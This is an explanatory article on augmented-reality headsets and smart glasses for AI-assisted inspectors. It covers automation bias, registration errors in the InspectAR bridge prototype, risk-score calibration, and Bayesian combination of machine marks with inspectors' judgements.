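# Augmented reality and smart glasses for AI-assisted inspectors: attention, over-reliance and oversight

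## Inspection, head-worn displays and machine assistance

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real world. For inspectors, who check objects, places or people for problems, the graphics usually mark something of interest, for example with a box around a possible crack or an arrow towards a missing bolt. Software makes the suggestion, a tablet, headset or pair of glasses displays it, and the inspector makes the final decision. AR appeals to operators of bridges, factories, cargo terminals and nuclear sites because inspection is hard and inspectors often make mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the error rate at one in a thousand for the simplest accept-or-reject tasks and at 20% to 30% for most real ones. In manufacturing, inspectors miss real defects much more often than they report defects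 that are not there.

### Search and decision

Colin Drury, an engineer who studied inspection for decades, divides the job into five steps: setting up, presenting the item, searching it, deciding about what the search turned up, and responding. Most errors occur in searching and deciding. In the search step, the inspector looks for spots that might be a defect or a threat, and in the decision step, judges whether they are. An airport screener examining an X-ray image of a suitcase can therefore miss a knife by never looking at it, or by looking at it and mistaking it for a ruler. An arrow pointing at the knife corrects the search error but helps much less with the decision error.

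Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, tested this division between search and decision on 416 working airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a home-made bomb. In the model, the longer someone searches, the likelier they are to come across the threat, so the share of threats found rises with time and then levels off. The rise reflects search and the ceiling reflects decision, because more time does not help a person who has already looked at the bomb and not recognised it. Curves of this shape explained about 80% of the variation in the screeners' data on average. Screeners who had practised on a training program were quicker at both finding bombs and recognising them. The method infers the two parts from response times rather than eye movements, so it describes groups of responses better than it explains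 any single miss.

For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues built a mock highway bridge at Purdue University with 70 known cracks in its painted steel. They hung the specimens about 25 feet up and sent 30 trained inspectors past them in a man-lift. The inspectors took just over four hours on average and found 65% of the cracks. The best inspector found 86% and the worst 31%. Longer cracks were generally easier to find, but 23 of the 30 inspectors found a half-inch crack at a rivet hole, while none found a crack of three and a quarter inches along the edge of a weld. Campbell and colleagues recorded what the inspectors wrote down but not where they looked, so we don't know whether the inspectors failed to look at that weld or looked at it and didn't see the crack. Knowing which would help in designing inspection aids.

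### Hits, misses and the readiness to say "defect"

An inspector's yes-or-no answer about an item has four possible outcomes.

| | Inspector reports a defect or threat | Inspector clears the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect or threat present** | Hit | Miss |
| **Nothing wrong** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The number of hits alone is a poor measure of skill, because an inspector can catch every defect by rejecting every item. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells defects from harmless items, from criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a defect. An inspector with a lenient criterion gets more hits but also more false alarms than one with a strict criterion, so raising hits without raising false alarms requires better sensitivity.

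Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, deliberately shifted screeners' decision criterion. They asked 31 certified airport screeners to judge some bags as they would at work, and to clear others only if they could recognise every object as harmless. A third of the screeners hardly changed their behaviour, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Among the remaining 21, the hit rate for threats familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, and the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking suggested that the instruction had changed the screeners' decisions rather than their search. Their eyes landed on a familiar threat in 71% of the images before the change and 74% after it, a difference well within chance. Correctly clearing a harmless bag took about 11 seconds under the stricter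 instruction, up from 7.

The experiment also suggests that d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of sensitivity, can mislead. It measures how far apart the evidence from harmless items and the evidence from real threats lie on average, relative to how much each varies. In Sterchi and colleagues' data, d′ fell when screeners became more lenient, meaning readier to say "threat", but a measure that allows threats to vary more than harmless bags stayed level. A drop in d′ after a new aid is introduced may therefore reflect only this greater readiness. Half the bags in this test contained a prohibited item, far above the prevalence (the share of items with a real defect or threat) at an airport, and prevalence itself shifts the criterion for saying "threat".

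On the Purdue bridge, each inspector raised between 14 and 268 false alarms. Some inspectors were better than others at telling a crack from a scratch or a run in the paint. If they had differed only in how readily they reported a crack, those who reported the most would also have found the most real cracks, but they did not.

Detection software also has a sensitivity and a criterion. It typically gives each item or region a risk score for how suspicious it is and marks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more marks, both correct and false, as a more lenient criterion does in a person.

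### What the devices can show

An AR headset, such as Microsoft's HoloLens, is a head-worn display that can fix graphics to places in the real scene. Its sensors track the wearer's head and map the surroundings, so a box drawn around a weld stays on the weld as the wearer walks past. Smart glasses are lighter eyewear with a camera, a small display or both. Those with a display can show a line of text, a photograph of the part, an arrow or a risk score, but many models cannot keep a graphic fixed to a real object. Glasses with a camera and no display can send video to software or to a distant colleague, but the wearer has to hear the answer or read it on another screen.

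Tablets and phones show the camera's picture of the object with graphics laid over it. This is also AR, and it can be precise, but it occupies the inspector's hands. The inspector can lower the tablet to look at the bare object, which takes more deliberate effort with a head-worn display. By contrast, a baggage screener at a desktop screen examines an X-ray image and never sees the inside of the bag directly, so a box on that image sits exactly where the software put it and cannot become misaligned with a real scene. Much of the research on people and imperfect detectors comes from desktop screens. It applies more directly to how people judge a marked spot than to what a person walking round a bridge will notice.

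A cue is any mark, arrow, box or picture that shows the inspector where to look or what to look for. For attention, a cue's position matters as much as the device. An overlay is a cue fixed to the world. It is drawn over or attached to the object it refers to, such as a rivet, and leaves the view when the inspector looks elsewhere. If the device has miscalculated its own position, the overlay marks the wrong rivet. Other cues, such as a score in the corner of the lens, are fixed to the display and stay in the same place in the wearer's view wherever the head turns. They cannot land on the wrong rivet, but the inspector has to work out what they refer to and cannot look away from them.

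### Automation bias and automation complacency

Inspectors wearing the display are supposed to notice the detector's errors, but two habits make this harder. Automation bias is following a machine's advice without adequately checking the evidence behind it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) stresses that people do this even when contradictory information is in front of them. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate warrants. It can occur without any advice, as when the display shows no marks and an inspector has stopped looking at unmarked steel.

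Automation bias and complacency typically lead to different errors. An inspector who rejects a sound weld because the software drew a box on it has acted on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. An inspector who misses a crack that the software did not flag has made an error of omission. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. In practice, the two types of error can overlap, as when an inspector misses a crack because the display wrongly put a green tick on the weld.

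Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, attributes both to people giving too little attention to evidence that would expose the machine's mistake. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, as they do for an inspector who is also steering a lift and filling in a form. The review found both problems in novices and experts. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The review predates today's machine-learning detectors, so it cannot show how often people make these errors with current tools, but its findings are a reason not to assume that experienced inspectors are immune.

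Over-reliance means accepting machine advice that is wrong. Under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right, does just as much harm in some trades. An inspector who has dismissed a long run of false alarms may well dismiss an alarm about a real crack.

### The saved search and the lost check

Search is the part of inspection that people do worst, so it is the natural part to hand over to machines. See and colleagues' paper includes the proposal that AR could "essentially eliminate" search and leave inspectors free to concentrate on the decision. The same paper supports this optimism with work from 1993, which found that people, sensors and computers together typically did better than any of them alone.

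It also contains the objection that when a machine does the finding, an active task may become a passive one in which the person supervises equipment and makes spot checks. People are poor at staying alert in that role. By removing the need to search, the display also removes the inspector's only chance of coming across something the machine missed.

Suppose, for illustration, that software marks 90 of 100 cracks and the inspector judges every marked spot correctly. If the inspector also searches the unmarked steel and finds cracks there at the 65% rate of the Purdue course, they will find six or seven of the remaining ten. If they check only the marks, they will find none of those ten. Six or seven is probably too high, since the cracks software misses may be faint ones that people miss too, and a tired inspector with no software would do worse than either arrangement. The aid can therefore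 raise the total number of cracks found while removing the independent check the inspector is there to provide. A factory that wants fewer faulty parts may accept that exchange, but a regulator who relies on a human to catch the machine's errors has less reason to. The paperwork will not show whether the independent check was lost because, as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a record that a person accepted a result does not establish that the result is correct.

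### Where inspectors use these tools in 2026

Head-worn displays have been adopted most widely outside inspection. Vuzix (2026), a maker of smart glasses, announced in March that a large online retailer had moved from first deployments in Europe to a commercial rollout in the United States and Canada, mainly for warehouse work. Headsets have been less successful. Microsoft stopped making HoloLens devices in December 2024, although Williams (2026) reports in *HoloLens 2's Exit Exposes a Hardware Problem for Medical AR* that several medical products still refer to HoloLens 2. Many industrial projects never got beyond the pilot stage, and Alagusundaram (2026) argues in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale* that wider use depends less on headsets than on software that recognises equipment and fits into the plant's data and routines. Atheer (2026), a software vendor, names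 Volkswagen among the first users of a system for vehicle workshops in which remote specialists draw on live pictures from an inspection camera. Customs services have AI that helps officers read cargo X-rays, according to a vendor's account in Simply Trade's *Think Customs Is Still Randomly Checking Cargo?*, but it does not overlay information on the cargo itself.

Routine AR inspection is easiest to find on tablets. Park Woo-jin reported in *GS건설, 플랜트 품질검사에 증강현실 활용* in September 2026 that the South Korean builder GS Engineering & Construction uses them at four plant sites to overlay the design model on equipment before installation. The German service company Wisag had used the same software, Twyn, for a year and a half by May 2026, according to B&I's *Wisag beschleunigt mit AR die Qualitätsprüfung*. Twyn compares each part with its design, but AI functions that would automatically detect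 and highlight missing components are still only planned. Even so, Wisag already sends a part on to precision measurement only if Twyn reports a deviation, so the person holding the tablet is the remaining check on any deviation it misses.

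## How a machine's output becomes a mark in the inspector's view

For a box to appear around a crack, a camera has to photograph the crack, software has to find it, and the headset has to calculate where it lies relative to the wearer's eyes. Each step can introduce errors, but the wearer sees only the resulting mark, or no mark at all.

| Step | Typical error | What the wearer sees |
|---|---|---|
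| Capturing the image | Blur, glare or too few pixels across the crack | A missing or false mark |
| Detecting | The software passes over a crack or picks out a stain | A missing or false mark |
| Scoring | A real crack scores low or a harmless spot scores high | A misleading number |
| Applying the threshold | The cut-off is too high or too low | Missing marks if too high, false marks if too low |
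| Locating the head | The estimate of the wearer's position drifts | Marks shifted together, away from their objects |
| Projecting onto the surface | The headset's 3D model of the surface is wrong | A mark that slides across the object as the wearer moves |
| Drawing | The picture is late, or set for someone else's eyes | A mark that trails head movements or sits slightly off |

An inspector cannot tell from the absence of a mark whether the concrete is sound or the system missed a crack, for example because the photograph was blurred. A misplaced mark is easier to recognise, unless it lands on something that looks like a crack.

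InspectAR, a prototype for bridge inspectors, covers nearly the whole chain. Gabbard and Sarlo's final report to the New Mexico Department of Transportation (*InspectAR*, May 2025) describes a hard hat with a built-in HoloLens 2, a wireless router and a laptop. The headset cannot run large vision models and bridge sites often have no internet, so the headset sends photographs over a local network to the laptop, which can stay in the inspectors' vehicle.

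### From photograph to finding

A photograph's resolution limits how well software can detect and measure a crack. A crack 0.3 mm wide spans about eight pixels at 27 pixels per millimetre, but only about four at 13. Gabbard and Sarlo photographed 15 cracks at three distances and compared the software's width measurements at five points on each crack with crack-ruler readings. Errors generally grew as the camera moved away. Of the six methods they tested, their own had the smallest errors and missed the crack at the fewest points. Distance can also produce false marks. In a 2023 headset system by Mohammadkhorasani and colleagues, which Gabbard and Sarlo cite, the share of marks that were correct fell from 100% at close range to 25% at two metres. Detectors have improved since then, but a distant crack still covers fewer pixels.

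InspectAR uses two programs to find cracks in a photograph. One converts the photograph to shades of grey and treats the darkest pixels as possible crack, which preserves the crack's width but also picks up a lot of clutter. The other, a neural network trained on pictures of cracks, traces a cleaner outline but distorts the width. The software combines the two results and then removes stray fragments and small clusters of pixels, which could also delete a short, faint stretch of real crack.

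The team tested the combined method on 800 images not used in training. They scored each result by dividing the overlap between the software's crack and the hand-labelled crack by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Many results fell between about 0.75 and 0.9, as good as or better than those of the rival models. But the method also produced more zeros than the rival models did, and the team had not yet found out why. On a bridge, a zero would mean that the software had drawn no line on the crack or had drawn one somewhere else.

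Even before a headset is involved, a detector can also find the right object but put the box slightly out of place. In *Validating the Use of Smart Glasses in Industrial Quality Control*, Silva, Coelho and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to recognise the parts of a cylinder assembly. For nuts, it scored 0.96 when a box had to overlap the true position by only half, but its average score fell to 0.62 when much stricter overlap requirements were included. It usually found the nuts, but many of its boxes fitted loosely. These scores are too old to show what detectors can do now, but loose boxes matter when two small parts sit side by side.

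Instead of a box or a risk score, InspectAR gives the inspector a line along the crack and a figure for its width.

### From the image to the surface

To place a mark on a bridge, an AR system has to convert a pixel's two coordinates into a position in three dimensions. The standard camera formula, C = I × E × W, converts a point in the world (W) into a pixel (C). E accounts for the camera's position and direction, and I for its lens and pixel grid. The AR system has to run this formula backwards, but a single pixel corresponds to a line of points stretching away from the camera. A crack detected at that pixel lies where the line meets the concrete, so the headset also needs a 3D model of the surface, known as a mesh.

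On the HoloLens 2, this method put marks two to three inches (5 to 8 cm) from where they belonged. Gabbard and Sarlo attribute the error to small variations in camera parts, lens distortion and the headset's eye calibration. To correct it, they placed the photograph on a virtual canvas floating in front of the wearer, in a position that accounted for the existing eye calibration. The software then drew a line from the camera's focal point through the crack on the canvas until it hit the mesh. This reduced the offset to about 0.02 inches (0.5 mm).

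The mark's position still depends on the accuracy of the mesh. Suppose the mesh lies 2 cm behind the real concrete. The mark looks right from where the camera took the photograph, because it is on the correct line of sight. If the wearer steps aside and looks from 45 degrees, the mark appears to have slid 2 cm along the surface. Looking from a second angle is a quick way to catch this error.

The same geometry can also be used to measure a crack's width. In the project's first year, the software started from a point on the crack's centreline and moved half the crack's thickness in pixels to either side to find the edges. It then projected both edge points onto the surface and measured the distance between them in 3D. This avoided a fixed conversion from pixels to millimetres, which assumes a flat surface. In the later field version, the headset sends the laptop a scaling factor with the photograph,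 and the laptop returns the maximum width.

Keeping a mark in place while the wearer walks is harder. The headset tracks its own movement by comparing its camera images with a map it builds along the way, and small errors add up. Chinichian and Palm (2026), in *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality*, call tracking the most consistently reported failure in industrial settings. They cite Feigl and colleagues' benchmark of commercial tracking systems, including the HoloLens, in a factory-sized space of about 1,600 square metres. Distances were off by about 14 cm for every metre walked, or about 17 metres over a 120-metre path. That matches the average position error in the benchmark and makes a fixed overlay useless. Chinichian and Palm say later commercial systems have not solved the problem.

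InspectAR's early tests were more encouraging. Gabbard and Sarlo used Microsoft software that ties graphics to features the headset recognises, and tracked a user over 250 metres of a university campus. At a bridge in Virginia, virtual objects placed in October 2023 were still in position in November, although the leaves had fallen and the light was fading. The headset needed 15 to 20 seconds to recognise the site. The bridge test was less precise than Feigl and colleagues' measurements, because an object can appear to be in place and still be some centimetres off.

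Delay also misplaces marks. If a wearer turns their head at 60 degrees a second and the picture is a twentieth of a second late, a mark on a wall two metres away appears about 10 cm from its target until the head stops. A late result from the detector does less harm on a bridge, where a crack stays in place, than on a conveyor belt. A part moving at half a metre a second travels 20 cm in the 0.4 seconds a slow network might take, so the box may end up on the next part. Chinichian and Palm report that networks in real plants often fail to meet the limits that stable overlays require. They also warn that a drifting overlay can cover a hazard it should point out.

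Finally, the headset has to draw the mark to suit the wearer's eyes. Since November 2024, users have been able to skip eye calibration when they first set up a HoloLens 2, which saves time but may make the device less accurate, according to Microsoft's *HoloLens 2 release notes*. Inspection teams that share a headset have good reason not to skip calibration.

### InspectAR's automation study and field tests

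Early in the project, Gabbard and Sarlo asked 20 students and two inspectors to document cracks with four levels of automation, ranging from manual work to automation they could not correct. Participants measured the cracked area and the crack's greatest thickness at least as well with AR as with a tape measure. They liked to do some of the work by hand, especially when they could adjust the software's suggestions, and disliked the automation they could not correct. These results were close to the team's hypothesis that full automation would reduce inspectors' trust without making them more efficient. With only two inspectors, the study cannot show whether professionals differ from students, and a preference for making corrections does not show that people correct the right things.

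In the version that went to the field, the inspector places a marker on the concrete by pointing and pinching finger and thumb, then picks the bridge element and type of defect from menus. The inspector takes a photograph and marks out the cracked area. The laptop analyses only that area, and the headset enters the width in the record and draws a line along the crack. The inspector can use the line to check that the software has followed the right crack, but not that the width is right, because the line does not show the crack's thickness. A wrong width can also affect the severity rating, because the inspector can press a button that compares the measurements with national criteria and recommends a rating from one to four.

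Some of the bridge specialists at first found this design too limited because they expected the software to scan the whole bridge and highlight every defect as they walked. The team then showed them that crack software running without guidance produced many false marks on graffiti and delamination (a layer of concrete coming away from the concrete beneath), probably because painted lines and the edges of loose concrete can be as thin and dark as a crack. Inspectors also know things about the bridge that are not in the photograph. For example, two cracks close together may belong to different structural elements and may have to be classified or measured differently.

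Letting the inspector choose the area keeps false marks off the rest of the bridge, but it also means InspectAR doesn't help find new cracks. It would not catch a crack like the one along the weld that all 30 inspectors missed on the Purdue bridge, because nobody would draw a box around it. Inspectors still search for themselves, but markers from earlier inspections remain on the bridge as blue orbs, and an inspector short of time might go from orb to orb and look less carefully at the concrete between them.

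The team took the system twice to a concrete bridge in Socorro, New Mexico. Five inspectors and other transportation staff tried it in August 2024. Three of the inspectors returned in February 2025 and measured cracks first by hand, then from a distance with the system. Users found the menus easy to understand and the system especially useful for measuring hard-to-reach places, though some commented on the weight of the hard hat. The inspectors who returned had kept much of their skill after about six months without practice.

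The visits also exposed problems that had been less obvious in the laboratory. Changing light, the texture of the background and the way inspectors took photographs affected the crack software's accuracy. Hand tracking was unreliable, the network connection dropped, and some users did not realise that a menu lay outside the headset's narrow field of view. Both visits took place in mild weather, and the researchers guided inspectors to particular cracks. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how a headset affects the search for other defects.

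Gabbard and Sarlo expected failures, so they let inspectors retake a photograph, type in a measurement or ignore the crack software. In an early version, inspectors measured by touching the bridge to place virtual dots, which took more steps than using a ruler and was no more accurate. The team then switched to measuring from three to six feet away, where the headset might save the inspector from fetching and climbing a ladder.

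The researchers did not measure whether InspectAR was faster than manual inspection. Even after 30 minutes of training, the inspectors were much less proficient than the researchers, who thought a fair comparison would require hours of practice over several days. The team expects time savings, notably in compiling notes back at the office, but has not demonstrated them.

### A laboratory test with measured accuracy

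*Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection* (Sanei and Moreu, 2026) reports accuracy figures from a more controlled setting. In the study, 21 students and nine professionals checked the spacing of steel reinforcing bars, once with a tape measure and paper drawings and once with a HoloLens 2. The specimen had five horizontal and five vertical bars, some 15 to 30 mm out of place. Software compared a 3D scan of the bars with the design, and the headset highlighted spacings outside the 12.7 mm tolerance. The headset located the bars using a printed QR code, which is much easier than tracking a wearer across a factory.

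In both conditions, participants moved the bars to correct the errors they found. Afterwards, 86.8% of spacings were within tolerance with AR and 81.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. AR cut the average time from 440 seconds to 142. Much of the time saved seems to have come from participants walking straight to the highlighted bars instead of measuring everything. This is safe only if the software has highlighted every error. The accuracy figures depend on both noticing a bad spacing and moving the bar correctly, so they cannot show which of the two AR affected.

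Chinichian and Palm describe this as a wider pattern, with most estimates of AR's benefits in manufacturing coming from small laboratory studies. The rebar results are evidence that a headset can save a great deal of time on a small, well-mapped object, but weaker evidence that it can do so on a bridge, where InspectAR's software had to work in changing light and its users lost track of menus.

### Assistants that answer in words

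Some assistants avoid the problem of placing a mark by speaking instead. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear research centre, has been developing Inspecta, a spoken assistant for inspectors who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For *Hey Inspecta!* (2021), Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues interviewed eight experts, including former International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, about tedious and error-prone tasks. One was checking spent fuel, in which an inspector leans over the storage pool with a special viewing device and reads out what is there while a colleague writes it on a map. Tired eyes and copying mistakes can cause errors, and protective clothing makes writing difficult. A spoken assistant leaves the inspector's hands free and lets them keep watching the pool.

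*Inspecta Technical Report*, by Smartt, Elliott and colleagues, explains that from 2022 to 2024 the developers concentrated on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. The 2021 plan for a metal seal was to photograph the seal and its wire, read the number, compare it with the one expected at that location and log the result. This needs no overlay, so it avoids errors in projecting and drawing, but reading errors remain. A misread digit would usually produce a number that is not on the list, prompting the inspector to look again, but a misreading that matched the expected number could hide a swapped seal.

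Smart glasses with a general-purpose vision model can answer a wider range of questions. *Smart Eyes* (Glisic, 2026), a bachelor's thesis for the technical inspection company Swiss Safety Center, connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Google's Gemini models and tested the combination on everyday objects and industrial components, including under poor conditions. The glasses have a camera and speakers but no display. The system handled simpler recognition tasks in good conditions but was unreliable at reading analogue gauges and in the uncontrolled conditions of real fieldwork. Poor lighting made it less reliable, it depended on a cloud connection, and the glasses supplied images at a lower resolution than their camera sensor could record.

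The model also gave wrong answers with full confidence. An inspector can check a misplaced box against the scene, but a wrong gauge reading sounds just like a correct one. The inspector has to read the gauge to check the answer, which removes much of the benefit of asking. Glisic concluded that the glasses were ready for supervised work such as dictation and documentation, but not for unsupervised use where safety depends on the answer. A better model might read gauges more accurately, but it could not recover detail missing from the image or keep working when the connection drops.

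### Headsets still on sale

Both the New Mexico system and the rebar study used the HoloLens 2, which Microsoft says is now out of stock everywhere. Existing units received their last new features in November 2024 and will get monthly security updates until December 2027. Magic Leap announced in the thread *Magic Leap 2 No Longer for Sale in Japan?* on its own forum that it would stop selling the Magic Leap 2, the HoloLens 2's closest rival, worldwide in March 2026. In July, *Magic Leap Layoffs* (Williams, 2026) reported that the company planned to cut 193 jobs in Florida as it moved from making its own headsets to producing display components and helping to integrate them into devices.

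XREAL's AURA glasses went on sale for workplaces in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea in November 2026, according to FutureFive's *XREAL launches AURA Android XR glasses for workplaces* (2026). They have a see-through display with a 70-degree field of view and weigh less than 95 grams, partly because a cable connects them to a separate computing unit. The makers suggest using them to overlay data on physical locations. An inspection team would still need to measure how accurately the glasses keep a mark on a crack.

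Moving a medical AR application to another headset can require new validation, according to Williams. InspectAR would need similar work if it were moved, because its half-millimetre projection relies on the HoloLens 2's eye calibration. A projector that casts the mark directly onto the object doesn't need to track anyone's head. Chinichian and Palm cite comparisons in which people worked faster and made fewer errors with projectors than with headsets or handheld devices, though the task was assembly rather than inspection.

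## Combining a risk score with an inspector's judgement

Even when a mark is in the right place, the inspector has to decide how much to trust it. A risk score ranks spots by how suspicious they look, but it is often not the probability of a defect, even though a score of 0.8 or 80% looks like one. Of every 100 spots scored 0.8, more or fewer than 80 may be defective.

### What calibration adds

A score is calibrated if it matches how often defects occur, so that about 80% of the spots scored 0.8 turn out to be defects. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weather model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Such a model is overconfident, as modern neural networks often are. Developers can correct this by comparing past scores with known outcomes and replacing each score with the frequency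 observed at that score. In Nizri and colleagues' own rain model, this cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequency from about 9 percentage points to under 1. The share of correct forecasts stayed just under 80%, because calibration adjusts the probabilities but hardly affects how well the model tells wet days from dry ones.

A score can be calibrated on average but wrong for particular groups of cases. If 95% of large cracks scored 0.8 are real but only 65% of small ones are, and there are equal numbers of each, the score matches the 80% average but is too low for large cracks and too high for small ones. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes a bias of this kind. Calibration also depends on how common defects are. Scores calibrated on a collection in which half the images show a defect will be far too high in a factory where 1% of parts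 are faulty.

Missed defects are a separate problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a crack the software misses has no score to calibrate. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) handles such misses by treating every unmarked location as if it had scored zero, which is convenient for theory but is not a real estimate of risk.

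General-purpose models can give a confidence rating with an answer, but the rating may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *VIALS* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models interpret life-science images, asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Among answers rated 4 or 5, the best model was right only 30% of the time. Two models gave those ratings to more than 96% of their answers, so their ratings were of little help in deciding which answers to check.

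### From a mark to a probability

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99.

Odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of defective items that the machine marks divided by the share of sound items that it marks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are defective, and the machine marks 90% of the defective items and 10% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 9. Before the machine checks an item, the odds that it is defective are 1 to 99. A mark multiplies those odds by 9, which makes them 1 to 11, so a marked item is defective about 8% of the time. Counting items gives the same answer, since the machine marks 9 defective items and 99 sound ones.

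For an unmarked item, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth, which lowers the odds of a defect to 1 to 891. This means that one in 892 unmarked items is defective.

If half the items in a batch were defective, a mark from the same machine would raise the odds of a defect from 1:1 to 9:1, and 90% of marks would be correct. A vendor could truthfully demonstrate that figure on a balanced set of test images, yet 11 of every 12 marks would be false in the factory that bought the machine.

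A risk score gives the inspector more information than an identical box around every marked item. Suppose that 18 of the 108 marked items score above 0.9 and that six of those 18 are defective, while the other 90 include three defects. A mark is then right one time in three when the score is above 0.9, and one time in 30 otherwise.

People do not revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule prescribes. With a likelihood ratio of 9, someone who starts at 50% should move up 40 percentage points, while someone who starts at 1% should move up only seven. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found roughly the opposite. They showed each of 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Participants moved furthest when the AI contradicted a belief they had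 been nearly certain of, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when they already leaned clearly towards the AI's answer. The pattern held even among participants who knew how often the AI recommended each answer for each age group, which is what they needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

An inspector who is nearly sure that a weld is sound may therefore defer too readily when a box appears on it. People who feel certain are often wrong, though, so a large change of mind may sometimes correct their overconfidence. The participants were judging faces online and, unlike inspectors, had no trade experience to defend.

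### Adding the inspector

Suppose that an inspector accepts every correct mark and also searches the unmarked items, finding 80% of the defects there. The machine finds nine of the ten defects and the inspector usually finds the tenth, so together they miss an average of 0.2 defects, or 2%. If the inspector searches less carefully and finds only 20% of the unmarked defects, they miss an average of 0.8, or 8%. This is four times as many misses, but it amounts to one extra missed defect in about 1,700 items, which a supervisor would be unlikely to notice from day to day.

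The calculation assumes that the inspector never dismisses a correct mark, which is optimistic when there are 11 false marks for each correct one. An inspector who wrongly dismisses one correct mark in ten would miss 9% of defects that way, and 11% in total even with a careful search of the unmarked items. Accepting every mark and searching nothing else would miss 10%, but would also reject 99 sound items.

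A second assumption is that the defects the machine misses are no harder for the inspector to find than any others. Suppose the machine finds 90% of all defects and the inspector, working alone, finds 80%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 2%, as before. If the inspector also misses every defect the machine misses, they miss 10%, and the inspector adds nothing to the machine's total. If the inspector finds every defect the machine misses, they miss nothing. The same two hit rates can therefore produce a combined miss rate anywhere from 0% to 10%.

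Faint cracks, glare and dirt make inspection harder for both software and people, which pushes real inspections towards the worse end of that range. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, note that highlighting is unlikely to help if people and the software miss the same targets. In their task, finding restaurants in satellite photographs, the software examined small patches of the picture, while people could also use their knowledge that restaurants tend to stand on major roads. To learn where an inspection team falls in the range, its managers need to know how many of the machine's misses the inspector finds, which the inspector's overall hit rate doesn't show.

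### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence also distorts judgements about items that the machine has marked. Suppose the inspector notices a dark line on a marked part, and such lines are five times as common on defective parts as on sound ones. If the line and the mark are independent evidence, the inspector can multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios, 5 for the line and 9 for the mark. This gives odds of 45 to 99, or a 31% chance of a defect. But if the machine marked the part because of that same line, the inspector's observation adds nothing, and the chance is still the 8% implied by the mark alone. An inspector who treats the two as independent will think a defect almost four times as likely as it is. The same mistake makes an unmarked part look too safe when a shadow has hidden a crack from both the inspector and the machine.

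*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows when this mistake, known as correlation neglect, makes AI help harmful. In its model, the benefit of the AI is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from combining the two badly. If the AI and the person rely on mostly different evidence, the person gains from the AI even while making the mistake. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a strong one improves them. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. The model is theoretical and assumes that people do not get better at using the AI. It shows that a more accurate detector is not necessarily more useful if it mostly repeats what the inspector can already see.

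An experiment found evidence of the mistake among professionals, though in radiology rather than industrial inspection. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, extra information about the patient's circumstances, or both. The extra information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not, on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Agarwal and colleagues reported the same results in an August 2026 version of the paper. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

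### Either, both or a weighted score

An organisation can also use a fixed rule to combine the machine's marks with the inspector's judgements. Suppose the inspector judges all 1,000 items without seeing the machine's marks, and reports 80% of the defective items and 5% of the sound ones. Suppose also that the inspector's errors are independent of the machine's.

| Who has to flag an item for rejection | Defects found, out of 10 | Sound items rejected, out of 990 |
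|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 9 | 99 |
| Inspector alone | 8 | 50 |
| Either | 9.8 | 144 |
| Both | 7.2 | 5 |

The "either" rule works best when a miss has very serious consequences and a second check takes little effort, as when a flagged bag goes to a hand search. The "both" rule makes rejections far more reliable, since 59% of the rejected items are really defective, but it finds fewer defects than the inspector would alone. A workplace can adopt the "both" rule unintentionally if inspectors examine only what the machine has marked and then have to confirm each mark.

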